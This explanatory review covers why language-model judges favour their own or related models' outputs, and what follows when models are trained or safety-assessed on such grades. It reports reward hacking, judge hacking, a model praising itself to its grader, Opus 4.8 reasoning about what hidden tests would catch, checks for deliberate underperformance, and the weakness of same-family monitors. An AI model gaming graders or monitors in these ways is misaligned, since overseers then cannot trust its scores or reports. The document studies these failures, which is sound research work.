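Awuni and colleagues tested familiarity across whole families of models. No model in their panel judged its own text, so recognition could matter only if a judge mistook a related model's text for its own. Text from the judge's family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for text from other families.

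They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared family raised a judge's support for an answer. With controls for quality and length, the coefficient was 0.299, meaning the odds of support were about 35% higher for answers from the judge's own family. When they also controlled for how predictable the judge found each answer, the coefficient fell 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds.

The 61% describes how the regression changed, not the share of family preference that familiarity causes. Adding a variable to such a regression can change the other coefficients even when that variable is not a cause. Training on similar data might make a related model's text easier to predict and, separately, make the judge rate it highly. Awuni and colleagues add that predictability may partly reflect real quality. They measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. A smaller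 family effect remained even with predictability in the regression.

They found less support for style and length as explanations. Adding length and a general measure of textual similarity to the regression did not reduce the family coefficient. That measure does not capture specific habits such as using lists or hedging, so a preference for them could still contribute. But in *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that both the style of a response and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training influence self-preference.

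### Disguising the author

If judges favour text because they recognise it, disguising its author should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a reason for each choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The most informative pairs were those in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. In these pairs, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

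Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words with synonyms in an answer the judge had written. The judge then became more likely to choose the right answer. On pairs where its own answer was wrong, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Judges from other models reacted much less to the change, and human raters found the changed answers just as good.

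So wording matters, but perhaps not because models recognise their own answers. Even before the change, Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of those pairs. A preference for familiar text would also explain the improvement. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small changes from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on such changes altering a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

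Changing the style of computer code without changing what it did had a similar effect. Models' recognition of their own code fell in most comparisons, but not all. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with working ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after the restyling, although it recognised its own code no less often than before. The samples in this test were small.

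Disguising answers can also make a judge reject its own correct ones. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, replacing two words improved overall accuracy for six of the nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 percentage points.

Mahbub and Feng then disguised the other model's answer more fully by having the judge paraphrase it, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. The bias grew, though it should have shrunk if style were the only cause, and judges became better at identifying their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges chose the one whose content they agreed with.

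This result also makes the recognition scores harder to interpret. A judge asked which answer it wrote can often identify its own by picking the one it agrees with. It may then "recognise" an answer and prefer it for the same reason, without either judgment causing the other. This could explain the correlation of 0.63.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether familiar wording could outweigh a judge's earlier belief. Each judge compared its earlier wrong choice, supported by a reason the other model had written, with the right choice, supported by a reason the judge had written itself. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the right choice, while the two weaker models became less accurate. Familiar wording seems able to outweigh a strong model's earlier belief, but strong models may also write more persuasive reasons, and Mahbub and Feng did not control for this.

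### Shared mistakes

Agreement alone can look like favouritism. Suppose a judge answers every question itself and marks an answer correct if it matches its own, regardless of who wrote it or how it is worded. The judge, a sibling model and an unrelated model each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. The sibling shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and the unrelated model shares 4. When either model and the judge both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The judge then marks 90 of the sibling's answers correct and 68 of the unrelated model's, although each model got 80 right.

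| Candidate | Right answers | Mistakes shared with the judge | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sibling model | 80 | 15 | 90 |
| Unrelated model | 80 | 4 | 68 |
| Flawless model | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The sibling loses 5 marks for mistakes that the judge does not share, and another 5 for right answers to questions that the judge got wrong. The flawless model loses 20 marks, all for right answers to questions that the judge got wrong. It scores below both the judge and the sibling, although the judge treated every candidate the same way. Hiding which model wrote each answer, or rewording the answers, would not change these scores.

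To see whether real judges behave like this, researchers need a measure of how often two models make the same mistakes. Simple agreement will not do, because accurate models agree often anyway. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their mistakes independently, both will be right or both will be wrong on a share of questions equal to

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

For two models with 90% accuracy this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and for two with 50% accuracy it is 50%. *Error consistency* removes this chance agreement:

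k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the agreement that researchers actually observe. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and 5 of these are the same questions. Both are right on 85 questions and both are wrong on 5, so c_obs is 0.90 and k is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If their mistakes were independent, k would be 0.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure in two ways. Theirs, called CAPA, counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options do not count as complete opposites. For each question, the observed agreement is

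p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …,

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first model gives to option A, and so on. CAPA averages this over all the questions and then removes chance agreement as before, assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

In the example above, suppose each question has four options, both models are always certain, and they choose the same wrong option on only 3 of the 5 questions they both get wrong. Observed agreement falls to 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, and CAPA is about 0.36.

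Goel and colleagues put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had been right less often on the multiple-choice version (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

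The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, when the candidates' accuracy was held constant. The imaginary judge would produce such a correlation, but Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation. To do so, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, which could raise their scores too.

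Choosing a judge from outside the candidate's family may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Yes-or-no criteria

A judge might be less biased if it only had to check precise facts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges yes-or-no criteria that a computer could also check, such as whether a response avoided commas or whether a program would pass a particular test. For the criteria that each output failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided each judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models' outputs. This ratio is 1 if the judge has no self-preference.

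On the programming tests, 10 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 128 (38%) of the 337 tests it had failed, but wrongly passed unrelated models' code on only 1.9% of the tests they had failed, a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8. The bias was weaker than in pairwise comparisons. Pombal and colleagues suggest this is because judges can identify their own answer more easily when they see two side by side.

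Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 passes its own faulty code more often just because its mistakes are harder to spot than those of weaker models. They compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own code about 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, so the difficulty of the tests is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-5 may have misread a problem when writing the program and misread it again when judging. The comparison does not rule this out, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

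The imaginary judge would also have a high ratio, even though it favours no model. It passes all of its own wrong answers, 75% of its sibling's and 20% of the unrelated model's, so its ratio is 5 for itself and 3.75 for its sibling.

Pombal and colleagues then tested recognition, perplexity and length separately. They calculated the ratio for outputs that judges did and did not identify as their own, for outputs that judges found highly predictable, and for short and long outputs:

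| Outputs compared | Following instructions | Medical advice | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified as the judge's own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not identified as its own | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Most predictable quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

Recognition made the clearest difference in programming tasks. Judges were too lenient towards code they identified as their own, and stricter than usual with their own code when they did not recognise it. But a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it believes the program is correct, so it is uncertain whether recognition causes the leniency or results from it. Recognition made little difference when judges checked whether responses followed instructions.

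If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should be close to 1 among equally predictable outputs. For programming, it was still 1.48 in the most predictable quarter. This counts against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, though not decisively, because a quarter of all outputs is a broad group and a judge's own text may still be the most predictable part of it. Judges' own outputs rarely fell into the other three quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable. The test also left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because it needed access to the judges' probabilities.

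Output length mattered for programming and slightly for medical advice, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to check. But length cannot explain all of the bias, because the judges' own longest programs still had a high ratio when compared with other models' programs of similar length.

Medical advice has no computer-checkable answer, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five model judges as the reference. By that standard, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Self-preference tended to be stronger on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, which may be more subjective, but the estimates for individual topics were imprecise.

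Self-recognition does not explain the family results well. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own code but 9.0 for GPT-5's. It may have misidentified GPT-5's code as its own, or the two models may make similar mistakes. GPT-5's rare mistakes may also be especially hard to spot.

### Judges of image captions

Judges that read both images and text also show family preference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 such models caption 4,500 images and score the captions. After adjusting for how strictly each model scored and how well it wrote, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Four models built on Qwen language models also tended to favour one another.

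LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. One reuses some of its training data and its connector, which passes information from the image to the language model. The other builds on data generated by a later LLaVA model. This ancestry could produce similar wording, similar mistakes or both. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, but Koyama and colleagues could not identify the cause because developers do not disclose the training data of proprietary models.

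One caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like a case of shared mistakes. It described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave it a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have misread the image in the same way twice, although recognising its own caption or favouring familiar wording would also explain the score.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

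Recognition of their own text cannot explain all of the bias, because judge models that never saw their own text still favoured text from their own families. Recognition may add to the bias when a judge does see its own text, and the experiments with labels show that changing the stated author of a text can change its score. Length and general similarity of style do not explain all of the bias either, since family preference remained after controlling for both.

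Familiarity and shared mistakes are much harder to separate. A judge that has wrongly learned that ethanol boils at 87 °C gives "87" a high probability after the words "ethanol boils at". The wrong answer is then both more predictable to the judge and closer to what it learned. Comparing only equally predictable answers would also remove some of the effect of the shared mistake, so the 61% drop in the family coefficient is compatible with either explanation.

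An experiment could separate the effects of belief and wording by varying content and wording independently. A judge could compare "87 °C" in unfamiliar wording with "78 °C" in wording it predicts easily, then compare the same figures with the wording swapped. If it chose 87 both times, belief would matter more than wording. Mahbub and Feng's exchange of reasons comes closest to this, but they did not measure perplexity or hold persuasiveness constant.

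Style and mistakes are hard to tell apart in open-ended answers. GPT-4's caveat about the blue objects could be a stylistic habit or a mistake about what the user wanted, and we can't use an answer key to tell which.

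## Training a model on grades from itself or a relative

Bias in a judge's scores misleads people who read a ranking based on them, and if developers train a model on those scores, the bias also changes what the model writes next. The judge then helps to produce what it measures, like the slipped thermometer that controlled a heater.

### How a score becomes a training signal

The simplest method is *best-of-n selection*. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, often to train the model further on it (fine-tuning). A developer can also match a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to form a *preference pair*, then train the model to make the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the other, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *reinforcement learning*, the score is a reward, and each update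 makes answers with high rewards more likely. Training can run for hundreds or thousands of updates, so the model has many chances to learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic researchers used model judgments to train a harmless assistant. A model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, criticised its own answers according to written principles, then rewrote those answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and had it write new answers in pairs. A related model then picked the less harmful answer in each pair, guided by one of 16 principles. The researchers used these 182,831 choices, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

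People still wrote the principles, judged helpfulness and compared the finished assistants. Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human verdicts about harm. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the people who gave the earlier verdicts had probably preferred evasive ones. After too much training, some versions of the assistant replied to most of the harmful prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

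In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, they paired the answer with the highest average score with the one with the lowest, and trained the next version on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). That version wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

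After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the result did not depend on the model's own grades, though the two judges may have shared some biases. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

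The method depends on the model getting better at judging as it gets better at answering, an expectation stated in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found that progress can stall. With Llama 3 8B, the third round of self-rewarding added 4.5 percentage points to the win rate, but the fourth added only 0.6. Adding a step in which the model compared its own judgments and learned from the ones it preferred raised the final win rate from 35.5% to 39.4%. In both versions, the judge favoured long answers, so answers grew longer every round without a correction. Both therefore needed a rule to choose the shortest of several answers with similar scores, though a rule like this only works for a bias that somebody has already noticed.

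### How much of the gain is real

Suppose a judge gives an answer the score

s = q + b,

where q is the answer's quality and b is the judge's bias towards that particular answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same sum with a term for random noise, and defines *reward hacking* as growth in the average bias during training.

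Suppose also that q and b vary independently from one answer to the next, that both follow normal distributions, and that we measure each from its average. Selecting a high score tends to select both high quality and high bias. For an answer with score s, the expected quality is

E[q | s] = s × cov(q, s) / var(s) = s × var(q) / (var(q) + var(b)).

The covariance of q and s is var(q), because b is independent of q. The fraction is the same for every score, so the same fraction of the gain in score is real quality, however strictly the developer selects.

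If quality has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and bias has a spread of 0.5, the share is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If both spreads are 1, it is 50%. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best of ten answers gives:

| Spread of bias | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Share that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 100% |
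| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 50% |

The most biased judge reports the largest improvement and produces the smallest.

A judge's bias toward its own answers does damage here only when it overrates some of them more than others, for instance those that repeat its own mistakes. If it adds two points to every answer it writes, it will still pick the best one.

Grading the selected answers again with the same judge will not reveal the shortfall, because the judge has the same bias towards the same answers. It measures a gain of 2.18 again, although only 1.09 of that is real. If random noise had inflated the scores, they would tend to drop the second time. A judge with unrelated biases would measure a gain of about 1.09. A sibling judge would measure about 1.63 if its biases had the same spread as the first judge's and a correlation of 0.5 with them.

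The formula describes one round of selection from a fixed set of answers. Training can do worse, because the model may learn to write answers with a larger bias than any in that set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. An automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, and the scores rose even though the boilerplate contained no useful information.

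As a model improves, selecting answers by grade can also become less effective. If its answers become more alike in quality, the standard deviation of quality might fall from 1 to 0.5 while that of the grader's bias stays at 0.5. The share of the variance in grades that comes from quality would then fall from 80% to 50%. This might be one reason the gains from self-rewarding level off.

### Higher scores without better answers

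Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and they did not change during training. These are the results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 updates:

| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
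| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Correct answers, no judge | – | 61% → 65% |

The judge of the same family and size as the model ended up accepting nearly everything, while the model got worse. Even the 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The same training did help when it used correct answers (last row), which suggests that the judges' grades were the problem. This is less clear for a smaller model with half a billion parameters, which made no detectable progress even when Wang trained it on correct answers.

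A more accurate judge from the model's own family can be a better trainer than a less accurate one from outside it, so being related to the model was not the main problem. Late in training, the Qwen 7B judge accepted 47% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong solutions, while an 8B Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7B OLMo judge accepted 89%. Before training, the Qwen judge had been the best of the three at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

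In self-rewarding training, the judge changes along with the answers it grades, which can make its errors grow. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions for three rounds, with GPT-5 as the reference for both its answers and its grades. The model's grades initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training after reversing some of the correct grades. When initial agreement was 80.6%, the model barely improved. At 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%. For another model, training became harmful at a different level of agreement.

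They also compared this with training in which the judge stayed frozen. The first round was the same in both versions. When initial agreement was 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by another 12.8 points over the next two rounds if the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 points if the judge was frozen. Each repetition of Fahrenheit's mixing experiment would have left only an eleventh of the previous error, whereas repeating the self-judged training made the error worse, because the model learned from bad grades and then graded the next round.

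### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also reward itself without writing any judgments. In *majority voting*, it answers a question several times, and the reward goes to the answers that match the most common one. If the model gives that answer with probability p, a full round of training turns p into

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training follows the reward. With k = 2, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. If the question is when ethanol boils and the most common answer is 87 °C, the model becomes surer of 87 °C at exactly the rate at which it would have become surer of the right answer. For a single question, this is a vicious circle.

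Majority voting can still help across many questions. If a model's most common answer is usually right, the model does better by giving it every time than by giving it 60% of the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen3 model trained this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, it did as well as or better than a model trained on correct answers when tested on competition problems. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse to around 1,000 updates but did not prevent it.

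He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, it became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. The collapse seen when training on the whole dataset did not occur when they used majority voting on 128 problems or fewer, perhaps because training on so few problems changed the model only slightly. Results also depend heavily on the model. One Llama model collapsed within 40 updates, while a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning remained stable throughout. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) therefore advises checking any gains from such rewards on more than one model.

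Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, avoided the feedback by taking a majority vote of the model's answers once, before training. Their models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", earning 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. Models rewarded according to the untrained model's majority answers did about as well on new questions as models trained with an answer key. Neither group learned many new facts. Training mostly taught them to abstain on questions where their own answers had varied.

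Outside judges did more harm in one respect. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the Llama model refused to answer 98% of the untrained questions about such capitals that it could answer before. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. In another test, they changed only a grader's verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. The model refused 5% of questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

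A developer who watched only overall accuracy and the abstention rate would have missed this, because both were similar in a model trained with the same number of random rejections. Models trained on the majority vote of five judges from different developers still lost at least 85% of these capitals, because the judges rejected the same answers.

### Preference leakage

A judge can influence a model without grading any of its training data. Many developers train a model, the *student*, on answers written by a stronger one, the *generator*. If they then evaluate the student with the generator or one of its relatives, the judge may reward habits that the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, gave this bias its name. They distinguish three ways in which the generator and the judge can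 be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They chose versions of the students that had not been trained to follow instructions, since that training might have included another model's outputs. The three models that wrote the answers then judged pairs of students on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

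The *preference leakage score* compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. It is close to the difference between the judges, 18.3 percentage points here, whenever the students are fairly evenly matched.

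| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot cause the effect. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. When every comparison has a winner, any extra win that GPT-4o gives its own student, relative to Gemini's verdicts, is a win that Gemini gives the other student. Three people's verdicts on answers to 100 of the questions helped to settle this. Compared with those verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't rule out bias either, because two judges that favour the same habits in answers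 would agree even if both overrated them.

The effect weakened as the generator and judge became less closely related. With Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% when the same model was both generator and judge. It was 19.3% and 22.3% in two tests where the generator inherited from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the generator, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge was an older model from the same family.

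The score also depended on how the student learned from the generator. It was 23.6% when the student was fine-tuned on the generator's answers, 5.2% when the generator only supplied preferences for DPO, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt. Mixing in human-written answers or other models' answers reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

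Preference leakage is hard to detect because the judge did not write the text it grades and usually cannot recognize that it is related to the student. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, none did much better than guessing. Yet a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain distinguishing features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the leakage in that pairing. Instructing a judge to be impartial did not help. Outsiders usually cannot check for a relationship either, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

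Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 judged them than when people voted. Three models are too few to say much about how common the problem is, and GPT-4 and human voters may disagree for other reasons.

### When self-grading can work

Self-grading is most likely to work when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that often fails to find the factors could still grade its attempts reliably. Checking an answer for the boiling point of ethanol is no easier than producing one, because a model that hasn't learned the figure can't recognise it either.

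*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage with 37 models and nine kinds of task. Its *verifier gain* is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts, minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right, a judge that accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones raises the accuracy to 54/66, or 82%, a gain of 22 points. If the judge accepts 32 of the wrong answers instead of 12, the accuracy is 54/86, or 63%, a gain of only 3 points.

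Checking answers helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on tasks that mainly required factual knowledge. It helped least when judges checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked other models in their family, and most when they checked unrelated models. Judges were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more similar it was to their own. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from separately checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check themselves while solving a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for some older models.

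Training a model on its own grades can also keep improving it when solutions are easy to check. He et al. trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). The models graded their own solutions. After about 200 updates, the grades became less accurate as the models began to exploit the judge, but accuracy then recovered and the models continued to solve more puzzles. A model that had already learned to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. A less trained version succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, so the model must be able to carry out the check, even when it is an easy one.

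There is little reason to rely on the model's verdict when a computer can check the answer. The standard applied by a calculator, a program that runs code, or a formal proof checker does not loosen as the model learns. Developers can also use such checks for part of a task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a digital environment will respond to an action, reports that a model learned to praise its own output to the judge. The developers responded partly by basing some of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not affect.

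A calculator can't check answers to open-ended tasks such as giving advice, so self-grading there depends on the judge's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' results imply that the judge must be accurate enough at the start and remain so on the answers the model is currently writing. Somebody has to measure this accuracy against an outside reference, on examples they did not use to adjust the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge on 15 cases until it matched human verdicts 80% of the time, but it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

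## Safety and release assessments graded by the same model family

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how it behaves in far more conversations than its staff can read, so earlier models do much of the reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report from May 2026 on the model's abilities and risks, describes several jobs that other Claude models did in assessing it:

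| Job | Models that did it | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising and screening training transcripts | Opus 4.7 | Read summaries and related transcripts |
| Running and scoring a behavioural audit | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Wrote most of the scenarios |
| Scoring adherence to Claude's constitution | Opus 4.7 | Chose 40 areas to test |
| Looking for deliberate underperformance | Mythos Preview | Read the five transcripts it flagged |
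| Reviewing a draft of the assessment | Mythos Preview | Published the review and replied to it |

Opus 4.7 is the new model's immediate predecessor, and Mythos Preview is a more capable member of the same family. If Claude models overrate one another's behaviour, a new Claude model could look safer than it is.

### How Claude models assessed Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of Opus 4.8's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. The review found that in about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader instead of what the task required, for example by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Opus 4.7 could therefore find faults in its successor, but the 0.1% excludes any cases it overlooked and any such reasoning that Opus 4.8 did not write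 down. Analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested similar unwritten reasoning in a small but non-negligible share of episodes.

The behavioural audit used about 1,300 scenarios, ranging from routine requests to attempts at fraud. An investigator model plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the candidate uses, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.7 each investigated every scenario once. The helpful-only version lacks the usual safeguards, which makes it better at tempting another model into misuse. The same two models scored the conversations on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users. Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them never reversed a significant difference between two candidates. This is some evidence that the results don't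 depend on a quirk of one investigator, but two models from the same family could agree because they share a bias.

Anthropic tested how well four Claude models adhere to Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. An investigator model held about 1,000 conversations with each model, and Opus 4.7 scored each conversation on 15 dimensions, from −3 (clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment). Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on every dimension. In the equivalent test for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 as the judge.

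All four candidates in the Opus 4.8 test were Claude models, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was also the judge. If Opus 4.7 adds the same amount to every Claude model's score, the differences between their scores don't change. If it adds more to its own score, Opus 4.8's lead over it looks smaller. Self-preference is therefore a poor explanation for Opus 4.8's good showing against Opus 4.7, but it could still explain high scores across the whole family.

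Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.8 had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, which could let a model avoid extra safeguards. Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts for signs of this and for anything else concerning. A researcher read the five that scored above a low threshold and found no clear case of deliberate underperformance. This kind of review can correct false alarms but not misses, because the researcher reads only the transcripts that the model flagged. Reading a random sample of the other 775 would provide some evidence about misses.

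Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and compared it with staff discussions on Anthropic's internal messaging system. It found no false statements, but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable. Mythos Preview was not an outside reviewer, since it had run and scored part of the audit, but it did have information that the draft lacked. Anthropic also had to ask it not to read earlier reviews of this kind, because without that request it found its own review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and produced a very similar one.

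### When the candidate can influence the test

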